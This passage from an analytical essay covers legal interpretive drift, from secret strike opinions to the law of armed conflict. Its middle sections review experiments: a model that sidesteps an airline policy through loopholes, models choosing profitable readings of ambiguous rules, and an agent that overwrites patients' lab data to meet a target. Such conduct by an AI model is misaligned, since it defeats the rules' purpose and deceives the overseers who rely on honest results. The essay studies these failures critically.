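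The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 September 2026, Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted it as "working law", meaning that officials were using it as the actual rules for the strikes. An agency can't keep secret law by calling it confidential legal advice, so two of the government's privilege claims failed. Another claim, that the opinion is a protected communication with the President, might still justify withholding all of it. That protection can lapse if officials shared the opinion beyond the President's close advisers, so Engelmayer ordered the government to give him a private list of everyone who had seen it.

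The government asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that circulation inside the executive branch could never end the privilege. He refused on 27 October, calling its arguments "baseless". The docket in ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* shows that the government filed a new declaration and brief on 10 November, with further correspondence about the declaration the following week. In early December, CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported that he was still weighing the claim.

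The case concerns access to the opinion, so even a victory for the ACLU would not decide whether the strikes are lawful. Members of Congress have been able to read the opinion since mid-November 2025. One senator said it was broad enough to authorise "just about anything", while Executive Functions describes their reactions as split along party lines. For more than a year, the opinion has governed a military campaign while most people who might dispute its reasoning could not see it.

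### How Israel's position on targeted killing gained acceptance

Daniel Reisner, who headed the Israeli military's international law department until 2005, has described drift as something a government can pursue deliberately. In late 2000, during the Second Intifada, Israel acknowledged that it was killing selected Palestinian militants, and Reisner's department had to advise when this was lawful. The Intercept's *Israel's Gabriella Blum Helped Write the Laws of Drone Warfare* recounts that the department allowed the killing only of people who took a direct and active part in hostilities and whom the army could not arrest, and required every effort to spare civilians. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel called the killings extrajudicial and said his government opposed them.

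Reisner told *Haaretz* in 2009, "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it." MERIP's *Israel as Innovator in the Mainstreaming of Extreme Violence* (2016) quotes more of the interview, in which he said that his department had defended policy "on the edge" and that the idea was at first hard to fit into existing law. Eight years later, he said, it was "in the center of the bounds of legitimacy".

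In 2006, Israel's High Court ruled that each targeted killing had to be judged on its own facts, rather than banning or approving them all. A 2010 US Justice Department memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, quoted the Israeli argument from that case. In a 2018 interview with The Intercept, the legal scholar Noura Erakat said that once a state's position becomes a norm, other states can use it too.

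Gabriella Blum, who helped write the original Israeli guidelines, still thinks they were right. But she told The Intercept that the exception had ended up "swallowing the rule". The lawyers had meant it for the most senior targets when there was no alternative, but she no longer thinks armies limit it to those cases. On her account, people can come to apply a reading more loosely even when nobody rewrites its conditions.

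Reisner was describing his own success, though, and "the world" is an exaggeration. In 2003 the UN expert on unlawful killings, Asma Jahangir, called an American strike in Yemen a clear case of extrajudicial execution. A decade later, Heyns and Knuckey (2013), in *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices*, still considered the basic rules clear and accused a few states of trying to stretch them. Heyns held Jahangir's former UN post at the time. Repetition also can't be the whole explanation, because American policy changed abruptly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Israel's arguments were available when the United States wanted to use them, which is a smaller role than Reisner claims.

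### Is this just how law develops?

A lawyer might reply that this is ordinary legal development. Courts extend rules by analogy, each decision supports the next, and the law can end up far from where it started. In the nineteenth century, New York courts let an injured person sue a distant manufacturer over mislabelled poison. They later allowed similar claims over a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, and in 1916 over a car with a defective wheel. Few people today would want to reverse that. Courts also sometimes give weight to long-standing government practice where the Constitution is unclear.

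The reply is right that a shift in accepted readings alone proves nothing, and a few bold readings in a row don't prove a trend. Roosevelt's lawyers in 1940 and Kennedy's in 1962 were already far from the best view of the law, so a history that begins with Libya may make the loosening look steadier than it was.

The New York and OLC readings differ in how they can be challenged. In each New York case, a defendant who stood to lose money argued against the extension, the court published its reasons, and later courts and the legislature could reverse it. When OLC approves a military operation, there is usually no such opponent and no court. The Libya reading was at least public, so Congress could attack it, but outsiders can't respond to an opinion they haven't read.

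Corrections happen even in secret legal work. In the 2002 interrogation memo, OLC advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The memo leaked in June 2004, and Goldsmith, the head of the office, withdrew it that month. OLC published a replacement in December that rejected the old definition. But in May 2005 it issued secret opinions that again approved harsh interrogation methods, and it withdrew them only in 2009, under a new president.

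So ρ was above zero, but the corrections came abruptly, after a leak or a change of leadership, and the first one did not last. Much of the harm occurred in the years between them. An organisation that relies on later correction therefore has to consider how much harm will occur before the correction, as well as whether it will come at all.

### When a system learns from its own approved opinions

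An AI system could go through the same process much faster, but this is an inference from how such a system would work, not an experimental result.

Suppose the courier company keeps every legal memo its reviewer approves and discards the rest. The planner consults this archive when it drafts new memos, and the company periodically retrains both the planner and the reviewer on it. Like OLC's archive, this one contains approvals but no refusals. After a year it holds thousands of memos that treat waiting as part of loading. A model trained on them treats that reading as the law's ordinary meaning and a memo about a ten-minute wait at a customer's door as routine.

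The reviewer's mistakes would also accumulate. Suppose again that half of all memos are weak, and that the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the strong ones and 10 per cent of the weak ones. One in ten approved memos is then weak. If training on those memos raises the reviewer's approval rate for weak ones to 20 per cent, about 18 per cent of the next batch of approved memos would be weak, and if the rate rises to 30 per cent, a quarter would be.

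Faster software increases the drift because courts and critics don't speed up with it. If the system completes 12 rounds in the time outsiders need for one correction, it takes 12 steps of 0.1 between corrections, a total of 1.2. With ρ still at 0.2, the drift levels off at 6 instead of 0.5. Turnover would also do less to slow the drift, because a new model trained on the old archive starts with its predecessor's precedents, while a new head of OLC can reject an old opinion, as Goldsmith did.

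Training on past output could leave the standard unchanged or make it stricter if the archive included refusals and court defeats, or if the reviewer was too cautious to begin with. Readings become more permissive because the mission reward makes the planner keep proposing the next profitable step, and the archive records only the steps that passed.

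## What AI systems have been observed to do with loopholes and rules

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the closest documented case to what the argument predicts. In a simulated airline, the model found ways to change tickets that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to change. Several other experiments test how models treat rules under pressure, but in many of them the models broke a rule outright. Those results matter less to the argument than cases where a model kept to a rule's wording, because a competent legal check would stop an open violation.

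### The airline test

In τ2-bench, a set of customer-service simulations from the company Sierra, Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline agent and another model played the customers. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, so the graders expected the agent to refuse such requests. Claude instead found two ways to give customers what they wanted.

In some conversations the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer preferred, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". In others it relied on a rule that let passengers change cabin. It upgraded the customer from basic economy to a cabin where the policy allowed flight changes, changed the flight, and sometimes moved the customer back down afterwards. "This would be within policy!" it wrote in its reasoning. As in Evelyn Gregory's reorganization, each step fitted the wording, but together they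 produced a result that the rule existed to prevent. The model both looked for the route and decided that it complied, with no separate reviewer.

The model lost marks for using loopholes. It scored 70.1 per cent on the original airline test and 87.8 per cent on a version that Anthropic corrected. Anthropic also fixed other errors in the set-up and grading, so the difference does not measure how often the model used a loophole. Still, training that rewarded the original score would have discouraged the use of loopholes.

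Anthropic thinks that sympathy for the customers led the model to its permissive reading. When one customer had to reschedule flights after a death in the family, the model wrote, "This is heartbreaking." Its training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have taught it to side with users, but that is a guess. The case is good evidence that a model can find a permissive reading without being asked and may lean towards one for a user's sake, but it is not evidence that a reward selected the reading.

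The behaviour stopped when Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any route to a change. The model may not have inferred what the airline wanted, or it may have inferred this and still put the customer first for as long as the wording allowed. The fix would work in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Choosing the reading that pays

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models change their reading of rules to suit a goal, by writing ambiguous tax rules and then swapping the tax rates. A model that always reads rules loosely might behave the same way regardless of who gained.

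Suppose a 30 per cent rate applies to anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and everyone else pays 10 per cent. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated owes 30 per cent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if the rule covers only Texans. When the researchers swapped the two rates, the first reading gave her the lower rate. A model that stuck to one reading would therefore assign her the higher rate half the time.

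The prompt told each model to act as a tax agent and keep the bill low. The larger models and the three commercial ones paid the higher rate less than half the time, so they tended to change their reading when the rates changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most among the commercial models, though it was far from choosing the cheaper reading every time. When the facts were unambiguous, the commercial models applied the correct rate in at least 98 per cent of cases even though it was the higher one, so they were choosing between readings and seldom ignoring the rule.

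When asked about the tax case, many models answered that the government would prefer the client to pay less, and some cited the theory that high rates can reduce revenue. This weakens the tax result, because a model with that view isn't clearly working against the lawmaker. A card game with the same kind of ambiguous rule avoids the problem, because the commercial models always identified that their opponent wanted them to score low. The three ranked in the same order as in the tax case. In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that its card earned 10 points, then looked for and found a valid interpretation that would earn 90, which it claimed.

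This closely resembles the selection in the numbered argument, except that the prompt's goal replaces the mission reward. Choi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the effect of swapping the payoffs doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

In another test, models had instructions to keep as many of their possessions as they could while complying with requests, and a user asked for "some". Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials, although it could correctly say that the user wanted more than one. It did so whether it had ten items or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. People tend to exploit loopholes less when they have little to gain or when their boss is asking. The models showed no such pattern, which fits Schneier's view that planning systems lack the restraints people have.

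These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and an invented tax rule is much easier to analyse than a real tax code. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used actual US tax law to test whether advanced models could check tax-minimization strategies, complete partial ones and devise new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. The researchers, who hope tax agencies will use the method to find abuse, had asked for strategies, so this is evidence of what models can do when asked.

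### Open violations under pressure

Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, in which certified suppliers cost more than their rivals, mostly concerns a different kind of failure. The researchers tested three wordings of the environmental regulation, each at four levels of enforcement. Across the 12 combinations, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5 per cent of the time and the most compliant one 89.5 per cent. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted how often a model would comply.

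The 46 points overstate the differences in lawbreaking, however. One wording told the models that certification was not mandatory, so a model that then bought from the cheapest supplier broke no rule. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time, and the lowest compliance rate was 83 per cent.

Naming a small fine lowered compliance under neutral wording too, as it had for Gemini 3 Flash under strict wording. When the prompt simply said that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, adding the $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit cut Kimi K2.5's compliance from 93 to 40 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60 to 8 per cent. If "unlikely" means one chance in five, as the researchers assumed, the expected fine is $480, while breaking the rule saves $2,400.

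When a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. News of a fine against a peer company raised compliance, in Grok's case from 8 to 92 per cent.

Of the models' 6,743 non-compliant recommendations, 96 per cent mentioned the regulation, and most of those acknowledged it before overriding it. A reviewer who read these answers could catch most of the violations. But the study had no separate category for answers that argued the regulation did not apply, so its figures don't show how often a model defended its choice with a permissive reading. A side test hints at such readings. Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 complied far less when the regulation "recommends" certified suppliers than when it "expects" them, a distinction a lawyer might well draw too.

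*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. In one, a clinical trial needed at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file met the medical criteria. MiniMax M2.7 attributed the other 25 patients' laboratory results to "data entry errors", without evidence, and overwrote them with passing values. Like KPMG when it wrote its clients' statements about their investments, the model changed the facts rather than stretching the meaning of "eligible".

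Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models committed a violation in at least a quarter of their runs. Half of the prompts ordered the model to reach the target, while the rest only mentioned the benefits of reaching it. Every model that broke a constraint did so under both versions. Ignorance explains little of this behaviour, since seven of the 11 models that broke a constraint called at least 82 per cent of their violations unethical when the researchers later asked them to judge their own runs. Four language models did the main scoring without human verification, but in 96.5 per cent of runs at least three of them agreed on whether a violation had occurred.

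Li and colleagues ran the same scenarios on some older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the model from the airline test. It committed a violation in only 1.3 per cent of runs. So a model that almost never broke a constraint openly still worked around an airline's policy when nobody had suggested it. The two tests differ in many ways, and changing a bereaved customer's ticket is far less serious than falsifying medical records. Even so, a low rate of open violations looks like weak evidence that a model will respect a rule's purpose. The argument also requires such a low rate, because a planner that broke rules openly would fail the legal check.

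### When training supplies the pressure

In all these tests, the immediate pressure came from the prompt or the conversation, but the argument is about systems shaped by reward. Two experiments come closer to that case by training systems to pursue a goal under rules.

Liu and colleagues compared their trained model with several methods that generated the same number of plans without training. Training made the search faster and wider. The trained model's first five strategies covered 57 per cent of the amendments that had closed real loopholes, compared with 46 per cent for plain sampling from the untrained model. With the growing list of closed loopholes in its prompt, the untrained model matched only 43 per cent in total, less than it did without the list.

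Forty of the 72 sets of regulations in the experiment were invented, half of those set in fictional worlds, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised known loopholes. On these 40 sets, about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies matched none of the loopholes that the researchers had planted, compared with 25 to 29 per cent for the untrained model with the list. These shares include every strategy without a match, so some may be new loopholes and others may exploit nothing.

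Existing safeguards gave limited protection. The models' refusal training rarely interfered, because the prompts presented the task as ordinary reward maximization. Larger penalties and other changes to training slowed the search but did not end it.

The results of *LegalSim* are harder to fit to the argument. In its simulated lawsuit, two software agents act as plaintiff and defendant and choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Coded rules can temporarily block moves, and a simulated judge decides motions and sanctions partly at random. Individually valid moves can cause harm in combination. In one sequence, a party keeps making moderate document requests and offers to settle in between. The requests raise the other side's costs but stay below the level that would bring a sanction.

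An "exploit score" measures this kind of pressure. It combines the opponent's costs relative to the agent's own, the procedural burden on each side, and settlement offers made on a weak case, and it deducts points for sanctions. The table compares four ways of choosing moves. Win rates count a settlement as half a win.

| How the agent chose its moves | Learning | Win rate | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
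|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | None | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| The language model GPT-4o | None in the simulation | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, with a learned choice of tactic | After each game | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 games | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The agents that learned have the lowest exploit scores, even though the reinforcement learner was rewarded for burdening its opponent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if optimization drove agents towards abusive tactics. The way the score is calculated may partly explain the result. Its largest component divides the opponent's fees by the agent's own, so an agent that spends almost nothing can get a huge score without doing much damage.

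Other parts of the analysis are also weak. When the four agents played each other, the reinforcement learner had an advantage only over the agent it had trained against, which followed hand-written rules. *LegalSim* reports that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation, but the average score rose from 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to impose sanctions to 25.7 when the judge was most inclined. The simulation illustrates how valid moves can add up to an abusive pattern, but it isn't good evidence that training leads agents to such patterns. Its agents also couldn't choose between different readings of the rules, because the rules were code.

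### Sorting the results

The next table sorts the experiments by whether the act was arguably allowed, where the pressure came from, and whether the behaviour grew with capability or optimization. It leaves out the experiment by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who asked for tax strategies directly.

| Experiment | Was the act arguably allowed? | Source of the pressure | Did it grow with capability or optimization? |
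|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, airline | Yes, by the policy's wording | The customer's appeals | Unclear, though it persisted across saved versions of the model |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes, both readings fitted the words | Prompt | Often with capability, with exceptions |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Mostly no, except where the rule was optional | Prompt | No link to benchmark scores |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly no | Prompt | Mixed across model generations |
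| Liu and colleagues | Yes, unless the loophole was on the list | Training | Yes, moderately, with training |
| *LegalSim* | Yes, under the coded rules | Training, for two of the four agents | No, the agents that learned scored lower |

Open violations show no steady trend with capability. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40 to 62.8 per cent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size either. OpenAI's larger open model broke constraints more often than its smaller one (36 per cent against 29), while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 showed the reverse (29 per cent for the larger model against 44 for the smaller).

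Exploiting an ambiguity may take more ability than overwriting a file, because a model has to notice a second reading before it can use it. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, larger Qwen models were generally better at picking the profitable reading. But Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning mostly did not exploit the ambiguities, even at the larger sizes, so ability seems to be necessary but not sufficient.

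### The combination that remains untested

None of these experiments trained a model with rewards for accomplishing a mission while a reviewer judged whether its plans were legally defensible. Neither did the studies of disagreement among AI reviewers or of training that rewards persuasion.

A suitable experiment could use tax disputes that courts decided after the model's training data ended. For each dispute, the planner would choose among the positions the parties had argued, and its reward would be the tax saved. A reviewer would reject any position it gave less than, say, a one-in-three chance of winning. The researchers could then compare how often the positions the planner chose before training and those it chose after training had won in court.

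If the argument is right, that share should fall during training, and fall further when the researchers lower the threshold or let the planner submit more drafts. If the share stays the same while the tax savings rise, the planner has found better plans without moving towards weaker readings of the law. The result would also depend on the reviewer, so the researchers would need to keep its verdicts fixed in one version and let the planner learn to influence them in another.

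Testing for interpretive drift would require a further stage. The researchers would first record which positions each reviewer rejects. They would then give one group of reviewers archives of their own approvals, give a second group archives of equal length that also include refusals, and submit the same positions again. If only the first group became more lenient, the missing refusals would be the likely cause.

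Such an experiment could also test whether stating a rule's purpose restrains a planner whose training has rewarded thousands of loopholes. In the airline case, a sentence about the policy's purpose was enough to stop Claude Opus 4.5, but the model gained nothing from the loophole. A planner with that training might treat the same sentence as more wording to get around.

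## How the argument applies to the law of armed conflict

A planner that chose military targets would work under rules much vaguer than an airline's fare policy, and its mistakes could kill people. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how each side may fight, no matter who started the war. Its fullest statement is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

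### Where the rules leave room

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a "direct part in hostilities", a phrase the Protocol doesn't define. An object is a military objective if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries tanks to the front clearly qualifies, but a television station that broadcasts both news and propaganda is a harder case.

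Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal proposed judging proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would decide. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the same advantage and the same deaths differently, and that even commanders might disagree in close cases.

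Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful. They must also choose weapons, timing and warnings that reduce civilian harm as far as feasible. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances, including military needs. A planner rewarded for speed would therefore gain from any argument that a six-hour delay isn't feasible.

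The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Britain ratified it on the understanding that only substantial doubt counts, and that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023, after years of criticism, the department changed its position and told commanders to presume that a person has protection unless the available information indicates otherwise. This change made an official reading stricter, so readings don't always loosen over time. But the new wording doesn't specify how strong the information has to be.

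That gap matters more when software does the searching. Suppose a system scans 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians, or 495 men. The system has classified about 95 per cent of all the men correctly, but only 90 of the 585 men it flagged, about 15 per cent, are fighters. A reviewer who knew only the 95 per cent figure might have little doubt that a flagged man was a fighter.

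### Two disputes between the Red Cross and the Pentagon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, published guidance in 2009 on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC says the civilian must act in support of one side against the other, and the act must be likely to cause harm in a single step or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb therefore qualifies, but assembling one in a workshop doesn't, because somebody still has to plant it.

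The Defense Department's manual also covers acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight. One of its examples is assembling bombs close to the time and place of their use.

The ICRC worries that almost everyone in a society at war helps the army, from farmers to railway workers, so a looser test could leave few people protected. Its own test would protect a skilled bomb-maker for as long as he stayed in his workshop. Supporters of the American reading object that he causes more deaths than the person who buries any one bomb, and is harder to replace.

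The ICRC and the Defense Department also disagree about how long civilians who fight lose protection from attack. According to the ICRC, a civilian who only occasionally fights regains protection after each act, because nobody can reliably predict whether he will fight again. Only people whose continuous role in an armed group is to fight lose protection for as long as they have that role. The Defense Department rejects this "revolving door" for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities, because it would protect them between their attacks on soldiers.

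The United States and the ICRC also disagree about objects whose revenue funds a war. The US manual treats an object as a military objective if it helps the enemy sustain the war, as oil exports can. American lawyers cite the Civil War, when Union troops destroyed Confederate cotton because its sale paid for weapons. The ICRC requires a closer connection to the fighting. Almost any profitable business pays taxes, and taxes fund armies, so under the American reading it is unclear which parts of an economy remain civilian.

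In November 2015, American aircraft destroyed 116 trucks that carried oil for the Islamic State group in Syria. Before the attack, they dropped leaflets warning the drivers to run. The United States thus took a permissive view of whether the trucks were lawful targets, but still took precautions to protect the drivers.

### One strike under both sets of readings

Suppose an army planner proposes to bomb an oil depot at night. The depot belongs to an armed group, which sells the oil to pay its fighters but doesn't use it in its own vehicles. A man who assembles roadside bombs in a nearby workshop sleeps at the depot. Other people plant his bombs on a local road within days, and he does nothing else for the group. The strike would probably kill him, three oil workers and two people in the house next door. Assume that all this information is correct.

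In the table, the restrictive readings are the ICRC's and the permissive ones are the Defense Department's.

| Reading of the depot | Reading of the bomb-maker's role | Lawful targets | Civilian harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Restrictive | None | Six deaths and the depot | Unlawful, however great the advantage |
| Permissive | Restrictive | Depot | Six deaths | Lawful only if six deaths are not excessive for the lost oil income |
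| Restrictive | Permissive | Bomb-maker | Five deaths and the depot | Lawful only if this harm is not excessive for killing one bomb-maker |
| Permissive | Permissive | Both | Five deaths | Lawful only if five deaths are not excessive for both gains |

Under the ICRC's readings, the proposal fails before anyone weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The permissive reading of the bomb-maker's role changes both sides of that comparison, because it counts his death as military advantage instead of civilian harm.

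Even with both permissive readings, the army has to show that the advantage is "concrete and direct". Lost income might take months to weaken the group, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol excludes advantages that would appear only in the long term. The planner would need a permissive reading of this requirement too, and the argument would then rest on another doubtful position.

Both sets of readings permit some other strikes. If the bomb-maker went out and buried a bomb himself, the army could attack him while he did it. It could also treat his workshop as a military objective, because the workshop produces weapons. If he were alone there, the army could very probably bomb it, although the ICRC would still count his death as a civilian death. The restrictive readings therefore still leave the army a way to stop the bomb-making, with a strike that would kill one person instead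 of six.

A planner who reads the law permissively might reach the same conclusion under the rule on precautions. An attacker who can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. But destroying the depot also cuts off the group's income, so the planner could argue that the advantages aren't similar.

### War compared with tax

Tax lawyers and military lawyers both advise on doubtful positions, but the reviews that follow have little in common.

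| | US tax | US military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the position? | An adviser, then possibly the IRS and a court | A commander, often with a military lawyer, then possibly a military investigator, and rarely a court |
| How often? | The IRS audits few returns | Planned strikes usually get legal advice, but outside review is rare |
| How late? | The IRS usually has three years after filing | Advice comes minutes to weeks before the strike, and any investigation weeks to years after |
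| With what evidence? | The taxpayer's own records | Mostly secret intelligence and video, often with no access to the site |
| With what sanction? | The unpaid tax with interest, and often a 20 per cent penalty | Anything from no action to discipline or prosecution |

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Commanders had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber, and the top American general at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, once journalists had visited the site and traced the man's movements. An Air Force investigation found errors but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The mistake was factual rather than a permissive reading of the law, but its correction depended on reporters who could reach the site, and most strikes happen where they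 can't. Secrecy also protects legal errors, because critics can't answer an unpublished opinion like the one on the boat strikes.

Courts rule too seldom to settle the open terms. In 2011 judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted two Croatian generals, relying heavily on evidence that shells had landed more than 200 metres from any lawful target. In 2012 the appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard without setting another distance, and acquitted both men by three votes to two.

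The harm is also irreversible. A court can make a taxpayer hand over the money she saved, but it can't take back the military advantage of an unlawful strike or revive the people killed. Well-advised companies keep well within the law largely because a court can take back their gains, and that deterrent is missing here.

Criminal liability also weakens the comparison with tax. A commander who knowingly attacks civilians commits a war crime and can go to prison, while most taxpayers who take a doubtful position and lose owe only money. Still, the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, criminalises disproportionate attacks only when the harm is "clearly" excessive. Criminal law therefore deters plain violations better than arguable ones.

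Reciprocity discourages permissive readings of the law of armed conflict, and it has no real equivalent in tax. A state that bombs an enemy's refineries because of the income they generate has to expect the enemy to use the same argument to justify bombing its own. This restrains governments most when the enemy can strike back, and hardly at all when the enemy is a small armed group.

Military professionalism and allies can also keep conduct well within legal limits. Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, are often stricter than the law. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes because he thought civilian deaths were losing the war. During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets and blocked some of them. An AI planner would respond to such limits only if someone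 built them into its instructions or its reward.

### The cost of restrictive readings

A restrictive reading of the law can get soldiers killed. The ICRC's 2009 guidance included a duty to use the least harmful means even against a lawful target, which might mean capturing a fighter instead of killing him. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) explain in *Programmed to Obey* that the ICRC derived this duty from the general principles of humanity and military necessity, because no explicit rule required it. To capture a bomb-maker, soldiers might have to enter a hostile town at night, putting themselves and the residents at risk. If they can't reach him, his next bomb may kill other people.

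Restrictive readings can also reward an enemy that hides among civilians. If the armed group moves three more families next to the depot, the expected civilian deaths rise and the strike becomes harder to justify. The group then benefits from breaking its own duty to keep civilians away from military targets. The usual reply is correct that the families didn't choose this and keep their protection whatever the group does, but the group still has an incentive to move them there.

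The third objection is that the ICRC, which can interpret treaties but not make them, claims more than states agreed to. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected the least-harmful-means rule, and warn that states are unlikely to comply with rules they have rejected. W. Hays Parks, a longtime Pentagon lawyer, criticized the ICRC in an article whose title includes the phrase "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect".

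The ICRC's reading is therefore not automatically the best one. It looks weak on the duty to capture and considerably stronger on oil income, where other states have given the American position little support. Distance from the ICRC's position is thus an unreliable measure of interpretive drift.

### Permission to kill is not a duty to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument doesn't depend on which reading of the law is right. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They worry that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, would always use all the force the law allows. For the sake of argument, they assume that such weapons could follow the law at least as well as people do.

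One example, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers. He could have shot the man lawfully under any reading of the law, but he chose not to, partly because of the trousers.

A reviewer who insisted on the best reading of the law would therefore solve only part of the problem. Suppose an army could lawfully kill 1,000 enemy fighters under the strictest reading. Its soldiers kill only 200, because the others pose little threat, surrender first, or meet a soldier who, like Orwell, chooses not to shoot. A planner rewarded for each enemy killed would propose attacks on all 1,000, or on 1,400 under a permissive reading. Of the 1,200 additional deaths, 800 would be lawful even under the strictest reading, and only 400 would depend on the permissive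 one.

The result depends on the mission reward. A planner rewarded for ending a war quickly with little ammunition would also leave many lawful targets alone. Human discretion can increase harm as well as reduce it, since soldiers act out of fear and revenge as well as pity. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this, so they base their case more on the value of human choice itself than on compassion. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. A machine that imitated human restraint would weaken it, they concede, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

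McChrystal's order suggests that part of this restraint is easier to reproduce than they imply. A planner can follow a written rule against bombing homes, though Orwell's reason for holding his fire is much harder to write down.

### The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use"

In early 2026 the US government and an AI company publicly disputed whether a supplier could add limits beyond those in the law. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. It also told them to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general.

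Anthropic was already negotiating over such a term. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were contractual restrictions that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the department used the model.

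On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A department that followed the best reading of the law, rather than a strained one, could still do what Amodei feared.

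Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations from elected leaders. He had a point about authority, since nobody elected Anthropic and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's moral objections. But the court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time. One of his reasons for the designation was that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", so he was treating restraint beyond what the law requires as a security risk.

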